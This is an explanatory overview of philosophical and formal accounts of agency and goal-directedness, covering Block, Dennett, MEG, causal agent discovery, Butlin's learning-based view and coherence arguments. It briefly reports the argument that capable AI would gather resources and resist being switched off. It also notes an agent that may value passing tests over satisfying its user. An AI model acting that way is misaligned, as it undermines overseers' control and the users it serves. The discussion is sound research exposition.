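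Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. It would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

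The usual reply to Block's lookup table is that no one could build it. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, an hour's conversation might have 100 sentences with $10^{15}$ possibilities for each, which makes $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Read the Sequences' *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes Dennett calling the table a "fantasy". *True Believers* doesn't mention Block, but it provides the material for a fuller reply. Dennett says there that even a small increase in what a system can handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, so a brain that copes with as much as ours must have some compact and extendable way of representing the world. We can therefore infer quite a lot about a system's insides from rich enough behaviour.

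Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. He added that anyone who requires an intelligent system to avoid this explosion of possibilities concedes that internal processing matters.

The reply that Block's machine would be impractically large works well as a point about evidence. We are unlikely to meet such a machine, and a language model is far too small to store an answer to every possible conversation, though it may have memorised some. But Dennett also wrote that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to having beliefs, which sounds like a definition. If it is, he must either accept that Block's table would have beliefs or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour.

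### Agent or device?

Two groups of researchers have turned Dennett's idea into calculations. Both work from behaviour, so neither calculation would distinguish the table from Aunt Bertha. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining what a system does. A *device* description is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An *agent* description consists of a goal, plus the assumption that the system pursues it more or less competently. Given a record of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, Bayes' rule yields

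$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of those outputs averaged over all the agent descriptions under consideration, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions. The formula assumes that the two kinds of description start out equally likely.

Orseau and colleagues compared device and agent descriptions of a triangle that moves around a small walled grid containing four coloured balloons. A device description uses a rule that assigns a move to each combination of the triangle's last move and what is now in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are more than $10^{14}$ such rules. The agent descriptions cover only four goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of description allow for some errors.

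When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions were about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions were over a hundred million times as probable as the agent descriptions. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would have been unlikely to get there. The formula allows only agents and devices, so a triangle that moved at random had a 92% probability of being a device, even though neither kind of description explained its path well.

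The verdicts also depend on which goals the observer considers. One triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the agent descriptions did worse than the device descriptions, but they did far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation classed it as a device. Orseau and colleagues say the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains its behaviour better than a goal of avoiding walls. But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the calculation never compared that goal with the rule.

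Another choice is how to measure simplicity. If the device descriptions include every possible computer program, with shorter programs counting as more probable, some of these programs will consist of a planner and a goal. The device description of an agent then never has to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour agency. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for running time, which makes device descriptions that contain a planner less probable. But agent descriptions are not penalised for the time spent planning, so almost everything might now look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. Observers could reasonably make these choices differently, so Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective. Dennett's claim that the success of the stance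 is an objective matter therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which the result follows once the observer has fixed the candidate descriptions and their prior probabilities.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Something can be very likely to be an agent yet have a low degree of goal-directedness. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon was almost certainly an agent by the first calculation, but not a very effective one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of degree called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Roughly, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function helps to predict its choices.

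The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Measuring how goal-directed this behaviour is starts with choosing a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Next, the method finds the most random policy that achieves each level of expected utility the mouse could reach. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, a quantity that is largest when all options are equally likely and zero when the choice is certain. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability $p$ has an expected utility of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, and the most random way to achieve this is to use the same $p$ on both sides. A mouse that always found cheese on the left,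 and found it 60% of the time on the right, would do as well on average as one with $p=0.8$ on both sides, but would be less random. Because the method considers every level of success, a mouse that often misses the cheese can still count as having a goal.

Then find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse, and subtract how well you would have done by guessing at random. In symbols,

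$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of most random policies, $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

For the 80% mouse, a prediction of $p=0.9$ has an average log probability of $0.8\ln 0.9+0.2\ln 0.1\approx-0.54$. A prediction of $p=0.8$ gives the highest possible average, $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$. Guessing at random gives $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference between the best prediction and random guessing, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

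| The mouse's policy | Average log probability under the best predictor | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always left, wherever the cheese is | −0.69 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it cares about cheese doesn't help predict what it does. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score, because always missing it is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

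They prove that the measure has three properties one would want:

- Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged. This matters because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. The older method that they adapted doesn't guarantee this, and could make a mouse look more goal-directed if one simply doubled the value of the cheese.
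- The score is never below zero and never above the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. Choosing at random scores zero, and following the only best policy, or the only worst one, scores the maximum. A game with many moves therefore allows a much higher score than the mouse's corridor does.
- The score is zero for any utility function whose value the system can't affect. A mouse can't be goal-directed towards good weather.

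If the utility function is unknown, the observer can pick some *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and take the highest score for any utility function defined on them. MacDermott and colleagues use this to prove a result about instrumental goals. Suppose that a system's decisions $D$ tell you nothing more about a target $T$ once you know some intermediate variables $S$. Then

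$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le\mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

so the system looks at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. They call such means *pseudo-terminal goals*. In their own illustration, if an agent has goals for next week, they will already show in what it tries to bring about tomorrow. The practical advantage is that an observer needn't wait for distant consequences to find evidence of goals. The drawback is that the measure can't tell whether such a system wants $S$ for its own sake. Not every means qualifies, however. If the cheese moves around, the mouse takes the left-hand tunnel only on the days when the cheese is there, and it may not look goal-directed towards that tunnel at all.

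### The measure in practice

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying it one square further up than its move would. It gets 10 points in the goal square, and loses 10 on the cliff and 1 anywhere else. The team scored the agent's behaviour against this known reward, and also against the best-fitting utility function found with a small neural network.

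The first experiment tested policies that mixed good moves with increasing amounts of randomness. Between the least and the most random policies, the score for the known reward fell from 2.4 to almost nothing, and the score for the best-fitting utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.09. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the known reward in the other experiment, so even a little randomness seems to remove most of that score. This is probably because the policies used for prediction make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else.

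In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. For optimal policies, the score for the known reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising to 18.9. When many policies would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at the goal. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares. With a single goal square, this score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the known reward, although the best-fitting function should in theory fit at least as well. The search can get stuck on a function that isn't the best, so MacDermott and colleagues describe its results as lower bounds.

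MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score for goal-directedness depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. The score can be misleadingly low if those variables leave out the system's actual goal. Conversely, any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation gets the maximum score if the target variables are its own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough. Even Dennett's lectern would get it if someone modelled the lectern as choosing between staying and leaving. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, while critics such as Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

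The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different places. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one environment may only be correlated with the system's real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment from outside to tell the two goals apart, but leave this to future work. Finally, the calculation requires running many policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. They ran the calculation on a laptop for a 40-square grid, and warn that it may be infeasible for much larger problems.

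### Applying the predictive accounts to the five systems

The three accounts treat the thermostat differently. Dennett was willing to attribute about half a dozen beliefs to it, but pointed out that they would hardly be about temperature, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it differently. If it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy its own fuel, far fewer interpretations would fit. He thought there was no particular point in this progression at which real representation begins. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. On the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, a thermostat that always switches correctly would get the maximum score, 0.69 nats per decision, just like the perfect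 mouse. Their measure compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing, not with a simple mechanical rule. This makes it a poor test of whether we need to attribute a goal, which was Dennett's complaint about the lectern.

The mouse clearly counts as an agent under all of these definitions. The intentional stance works on most mammals, and Dennett notes that people use it to design better traps. Unlike the thermostat, the mouse also meets Bennett's condition, because it can reach cheese by many routes and in response to many cues.

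Orseau and colleagues discuss an example close to the game-playing program, the policy network of AlphaGo, which plays go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. List, whose account of free will came up earlier, declined to count a chess computer as an agent because one can equally well describe it as a rule from positions to moves. On the predictive view, that rule competes with the goal description only if it is also reasonably short. It also doesn't matter that the program no longer receives any reward, as long as the goal of winning still predicts its moves.

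The chat model shows how a badly chosen target can make the score uninformative. If someone scores the model on its own text and allows any utility function, one such function ranks the possible answers to each prompt by how likely the model is to give them, and it predicts the model perfectly. The score then measures only how far the text is from random typing, so a model that gave everyone the same fixed answer would score very well. The score would be more informative if it used a target outside the text, such as whether the reader ends up with a working recipe, and took account of what the reader asked for. Even then, a single answer provides little of the reliable and plentiful prediction that Dennett required.

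An observer may not know which file the language model agent will open next, but can predict that it will look for the fault, test its repair and try something else if the test fails. Few sequences of edits would fix a large program by accident, so success would be strong evidence of goal-directedness in MacDermott's sense, even if no one could compute the exact score. Failure would be harder to interpret because the agent might be trying but lack the skill, which is why some tests of language models adjust for capability. The result about pseudo-terminal goals also applies. If the agent's edits affect its user's satisfaction only through the test results, it will look at least as goal-directed towards passing the tests as towards satisfying the user, and an observer can't tell from any amount of this behaviour which of the two it wants for its own sake.

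## Agency as responding to the effects of one's own actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. It bases this definition on experiments that change those effects. For example, an experimenter could test whether a language model agent wants its tests to pass or its user to be satisfied by making the test results irrelevant to the user and ensuring that the agent knows this. An agent that wanted only a satisfied user would then stop trying to make the tests pass.

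A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, since it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise the calculation by Orseau, McGill and Legg, which considers only what a system actually does and could therefore attribute a goal to something that fits by chance. They also point out that a single choice between two options is already so simple to describe that attributing a goal can't shorten the description. But even a system with only two options can switch between them when their effects change.

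### The mouse on the ice

The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy. With probability $p=0.75$ it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

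$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.7$$

and if it sets off to the left, the chance is 0.3.

Three variables describe a single trial: the mouse's decision $D$, its final position $X$ and its utility $U$, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The decision affects the position, which affects the utility. Kenton and colleagues also give each variable a *mechanism*, which determines how that variable depends on the others. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for position ($\tilde X$), the placement of the cheese is the mechanism for utility ($\tilde U$), and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its decision ($\tilde D$).

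An experimenter can intervene on either layer. Picking the mouse up and putting it down on the left in one trial changes its position, and the mouse can't prepare for this. Moving the cheese to the left in nearly every trial changes a mechanism. A mouse that learns from earlier trials can adjust to it, and the experimenter records the policy it settles on. The policy depends on where the cheese is if, with the ice held fixed, two ways of placing the cheese lead to different policies:

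$$P(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde X=\tilde x,\ \tilde U=\tilde u))\neq P(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde X=\tilde x,\ \tilde U=\tilde u'))$$

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the value from outside. Setting $q=0.1$ instead of 0.9 swaps the chances for left and right, so a mouse that has learned the new arrangement goes left. The policy also depends on the ice. If the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four, it should set off away from the cheese.

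The experiment so far shows that the policy responds to the mouse's circumstances, but not what the mouse cares about for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter cuts causal links, again in every trial so that the mouse can learn of the change. If the mouse gets the cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up, it has no reason to take account of the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. If instead it ends up in the same square whichever way it sets off, its decision has no effects, so moving the cheese should no longer change its policy. If the policy still changed, it would be responding to the cheese as a weathervane responds to the wind, not because of the decision's effects.

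Kenton and colleagues call the link from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ *terminal* because the policy responds to $\tilde U$ even when $U$ affects nothing further, and stops responding once $D$ has no effects. If a terminal link runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, the first variable is a utility and the second is a decision.

Poisoning the cheese and putting it out of reach are two simple tests based on this reasoning. If retraining with cheese that makes it ill leads the mouse to go left, its policy depends on what the cheese does to it. If the cheese is behind glass on both sides, poisoning it should not change which way the mouse goes. A clockwork mouse that always went right would fail the first test, and a mouse that steered away from the smell of poison even when it couldn't reach the cheese would fail the second.

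### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turned these experiments into an algorithm. It changes one variable or mechanism at a time while holding the rest fixed, and draws an arrow to whatever responds. It then runs the link-cutting tests, labels the decisions and utilities, and groups those that terminal links connect into a single agent. The modeller doesn't have to know beforehand which parts of the system make decisions, or what for. The paper contains a proof that the result is correct under five assumptions:

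- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group in the graph, separate from every other agent's.
- Every agent chooses optimally after every change of mechanism.
- An agent that is indifferent between policies always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond through terminal links.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agent can learn about the change.

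Real mice don't choose optimally after every change. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm can still find decisions, but it may also report some that don't exist. The assumption about separate groups causes problems even in idealised cases. For example, if a robot and a person share exactly the same utility, the algorithm counts them as one agent. Its output also depends on which variables the modeller included.

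The method can still reveal purposes that a looser analysis misses. Suppose a company trains a system to recommend whatever a model of the user predicts the user will click on. Tom Everitt and others argued in 2021 that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions, because its score depends on predicted clicks, not real ones. But companies commonly build the user model from data on past clicks. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the data would be different, and so would the predictions and the trained policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system's influence on opinions could therefore count as goal-directed under the causal test, rather than only as a side effect.

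### Thermostats and the process that made them

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. A thermostat is therefore not an agent by this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They take the same view of most reinforcement learning, where the policy is frozen after training and no longer adapts when its actions have new effects. The agent is the training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

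Including the process that made a system helps to explain where a thermostat's apparent purpose comes from, but it also lets very simple objects count as agents. A rock cut to fit a pipe would be an agent if we included the mason who cut it. Including this process also limits what retraining can show. A game-playing program retrained with a reward for losing will learn to lose. That shows what the training process optimises, but not whether the finished program pursues anything, let alone whether it wants reward. Similarly, the LessWrong post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends calling the trained system a "policy", because calling every trained system an agent assumes an answer to the open question of which kinds of training produce agents.

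### Agency as a product of learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and several articles, the philosopher Fred Dretske instead held that a system acts when learning has connected its behaviour to what its internal states indicate. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state turns out well, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in the state, and it learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets. From then on, the state causes pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske was willing to call it a belief that red pellets are there. Since the consequences that matter are in the past, the bird would still be acting when it first pecked at painted stones that someone had swapped for the pellets.

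On this view, a thermostat doesn't act, because a manufacturer set up the connection between its sensor and its switch. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, doesn't act either, because evolution set up that response. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design don't. In reply, *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) argues that acting requires control, and that an artificial system acquires control only as its designers give it up. Räz's example is a simple program that defends points on a line against an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. The program starts with no rule about what the arrows mean, so the rule it ends up following comes from its own experience. The argument implies that none of us was an agent at birth, a drawback Räz accepts.

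Butlin argues that learning isn't enough for agency. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets all of Dretske's conditions. It learned by *supervised learning*, in which an algorithm compares each output with the correct answer and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Through this training, certain patterns of activity came to cause the answer "panda" because they occur in response to pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal, even though it has a function, as a heart does.

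Its training differed from reinforcement learning in two ways. It supplied the right answer for every image, and AlexNet's answers had no effect on which image came next. DQN, by contrast, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody told it the right move, and its moves changed what it saw next, so a move that earned no points could still put it in a position to score later. DQN estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of

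$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward it just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there by its current estimates, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future, as before.

Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where picking up a key earns 10 points. All estimates start at zero, each adjustment changes an estimate by half the formula's result, and $\gamma=0.9$. The first time the program picks up the key, its estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the formula yields $0+0.9\times 5-0=4.5$, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The reward for the key thus raises the estimate for opening the door, and the program comes to open the door because doing so lets it reach the key.

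Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*. On this account, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively because of a learning process with this sensitivity. The process must use information about how outputs lead to later inputs and promote some kind of feedback over whole episodes. A robot with a pre-programmed route through a maze isn't an agent, because it didn't learn the route. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally isn't an agent either, because pulling one lever doesn't change what it faces next. Kenton and colleagues do treat such a program as making decisions. Their mouse on the ice has much the same problem, since it makes one choice per trial and that choice doesn't affect the next trial.

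The two accounts also disagree about frozen policies. Butlin counts a program as an agent after its training has ended, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Suppose someone recorded the moves of a reinforcement learning program and trained a second network to copy them by supervised learning. The copy might behave identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training wasn't sensitive to where the moves lead. Even if the two networks had exactly the same internal connections, only the first would be an agent. Butlin accepts a similar verdict about "swampman", an imaginary replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp and has therefore learned nothing. A system's history helps to explain why it makes its moves, but anyone who only wants to predict them can ignore this difference between the networks.

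### Searching ahead

DQN stores how well each move tends to turn out, but not what the move leads to. Other programs learn a *model* of their environment. One, R-Max, keeps tables of the situation that follows each action and the reward in each situation. Before acting, it works through every sequence of actions of a fixed length and starts on the most rewarding one. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that systems which search ahead in this way have more than minimal agency, and that we may reasonably say they act for reasons.

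Model-based agents such as R-Max come closer to the standard theory, in which a belief and a desire together provide a reason. The table entry recording that the door leads to the room with the key functions partly as a belief. Searching ahead also makes it easier to pass the causal test. If the door now leads to a pit, DQN may have to fall in several times before its estimates change enough to alter its behavior. R-Max only needs to correct one entry to change every plan that went through the door.

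In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) argues that the essence of agency is the ability to make *counterfactual models* of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one did this or that. The argument draws on computational neuroscience and presents this ability as the one property that makes agents a genuine kind. Members of a functional kind, such as clocks, are grouped by what they do rather than what they are made of. The definition covers both natural and artificial agents.

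Several of Butlin's verdicts would change under this definition. Butlin doesn't count a planning program as an agent if its programmer supplied the model, because the program learned nothing. But the program does represent the consequences of each option. Swampman could also do this from the first moment of his existence. DQN, which learned a great deal, might not qualify.

It is harder to say what counts as such a model. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the causal definition and require an agent to represent how actions relate to outcomes. In their view, an autonomous car models what steering and braking would do, while language models capture only correlations between prompts and responses. This conclusion seems premature, since a language model could learn what actions cause in order to predict text. Butlin imagines a chatbot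 that predicts well how a user would respond to different remarks. If it could also evaluate where the conversation would lead, it could choose its remarks for their effects.

### Language models

Under the 2022 account, a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent. As with AlexNet, each prediction in training has a right answer, here the actual next word, and a wrong prediction doesn't affect what the model reads next. When the model is used, its own words become part of its input, but it never had a chance to learn to exploit this.

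Butlin returned to the subject in "The agency in language agents", a paper about systems that combine a language model with other software. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin notes that these systems aren't obviously agents, since they select their outputs by querying a language model. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on the paper, Butlin now treats a chat model trained only on prediction as a borderline case. Such a model can pick up new patterns from its prompt, but it's unclear whether it does this systematically enough to count as learning.

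A chat model that has also gone through reinforcement learning qualifies as an agent in this sense, but only within a single answer. The reward depends on the whole answer, so training can favour an opening word because of the answer it leads to. But training treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't reward a remark for improving the conversation three turns later. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, with a reward at the end, would remove this limitation.

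The slides give firmer verdicts on systems with more software around the model. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town with 25 characters, each a language model with a store of memories, a list of goals and a routine for drawing general conclusions from recent events. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and coordinated the event. Butlin accepts that these characters are agents, but not that they have desires. The clearest case is Reflexion, a system built to evaluate its own attempts and use what it learns in the next one. The language model itself doesn't need to change for this kind of learning, because the surrounding software can store the lessons as text.

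### Verdicts on the five systems

As in the earlier table, some of these verdicts come from applying an account's criteria to cases it doesn't discuss.

| System | Kenton and colleagues, system alone | Kenton and colleagues, with the process that made it | Dretske | Butlin | Davoody Beni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes, for learned behaviour | Yes, if it learned the route | Probably |
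| Game-playing program | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it searches ahead |
| Chat model, one answer | Unclear | Yes, if reinforcement learning trained it | Yes, if AlexNet acts | Yes after reinforcement learning, with a reservation | Unclear |
| Language model agent | Yes, for changes it can notice | Yes | Yes, if AlexNet acts | Yes, if it learns from results | Probably |

A mouse that has learned its way to the cheese is the easiest case. Dretske wouldn't count an inborn startle reflex as an action. For Davoody Beni, it matters whether the mouse represents the cheese at the end of the left-hand tunnel or is just used to turning left.

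If the rules of a game changed so that positions that used to win now lost, a game-playing program with a frozen policy and no search would keep steering towards those positions until someone retrained it. On the causal definition, the program considered alone is therefore not an agent. But for Butlin it is still acting, because it makes those moves as a result of having learned that they led to wins.

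The chat model receives no information about what its answer led to, so it can respond to a change in the effects of its answers only if the prompt mentions the change. The language model agent can observe such changes itself. If a command that used to run the tests starts deleting files, the agent may detect the missing files and stop using the command. Kenton and colleagues, who think humans reliably pass their test, mention that it is easy to tell a human in words that an action now has different consequences. A user can warn this agent in the same way. However, its network is frozen, like the game-playing program's, so one could also say that it follows a single fixed policy that takes the warning as one more input. Whether it has adapted then depends on whether we treat the warning as part of the situation in which it acts or as information that its actions now have different effects.

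## Agents as optimisers in agent foundations

Kenton and colleagues' proof that their algorithm finds agents relies on the assumption that every agent maximises its utility. Researchers in *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what ideal and real agents are, took this view of agents from economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some researchers think this describes any sufficiently capable agent. Others doubt it and have looked for definitions that don't start from preferences.

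### The utility theorem

The conditions apply to preferences between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
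- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both options carry the same chance of yielding C instead.

An agent meets all four if and only if there is a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Numbers like the mouse's 1 for a crumb and 3 for a whole piece of cheese could therefore come from its preferences. By continuity, there is some chance of getting the whole piece, and nothing otherwise, that the mouse finds as good as getting a crumb for sure. If that chance is one in three, the crumb is worth a third as much as the whole piece. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

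In these theorems, as in Davidson's account, beliefs and desires together favour an action, but each belief and desire also has a strength. The theorems do not include his requirement that the beliefs and desires cause the action. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that it may be possible to fit a utility function and beliefs even to a system that acts purely at random.

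The usual argument for the four conditions is that agents that violate them would lose out. Suppose a shopping program prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. It starts with tea and a dollar. A trader offers juice for the tea, coffee for the juice and then tea for the coffee, collecting a cent each time. The program now has tea again, but only 97 cents. After 33 rounds, it has tea and one cent. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The program's strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another strategy, such as refusing every swap, would have been better in some respect the program cares about and worse in none.

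Writers on AI, including Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, built *coherence arguments* on cases like this. They argued that a very capable agent would notice such losses and stop them, so we should expect it to behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Many readers further concluded that it would be goal-directed, and would therefore gather resources and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

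### Does everything maximise something?

Rohin Shah objected to that further step, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take any policy, and let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the next action. Then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can score higher. (If the run might end early, a policy could score more by breaking the pattern once to prolong the run, so the function must award nothing after the first departure.) A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility. So does the shopping program, if we suppose it values histories in which it trades in circles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent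 with coherence.

The trick works because the function assigns utility to whole histories. If only the final drink and sum of money mattered, trading in circles would be a waste. But the theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, and many ordinary aims, such as keeping a promise, depend on how things came about as well as how they end up.

Shah is right about the theorem, and most of his critics concede this. They reply that the theorem was only part of the argument, and that training should weed out a tendency to run in circles because it usually rewards a system for its results. Shah agrees that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but says this conclusion rests on facts about how people build AI, which no theorem about preferences can supply. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the weaker claim that coherence pushes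 systems towards goal-directedness without guaranteeing it. A system that partly pursues outcomes could have a reason to drop habits that work against those outcomes, so the push would depend on the system already caring about outcomes.

Another reply is that Shah's utility function should not count, because writing it down takes as long as writing down the policy. It is not a real pattern by Dennett's standard, and maximum entropy goal-directedness has the same problem when the target variables are a system's own actions. Shah allows for this too. A utility function that a machine stores has to be fairly simple, and he expects a machine that maximises one to be goal-directed most of the time. The evidence for a goal would then come from what the machine stores, not from our ability to describe its behaviour as maximising something.

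### Must an incoherent agent lose?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley criticised an earlier step in the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four conditions to a utility function, but it doesn't show that an agent without a utility function will lose something. Showing that also requires money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions about how the agent will choose.

Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose a woman can't decide between a jewelled egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg with a dollar added to the album. If she still can't decide, she has a *preferential gap* between the two, which completeness rules out.

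A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering her two swaps. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her a dollar poorer. She could avoid this by following a rule of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone, and since she doesn't prefer it to the album, refusing wouldn't go against her preferences. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every such pump without requiring it to act against its preferences, provided that it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four conditions in 2022, but those for the other three assume completeness.

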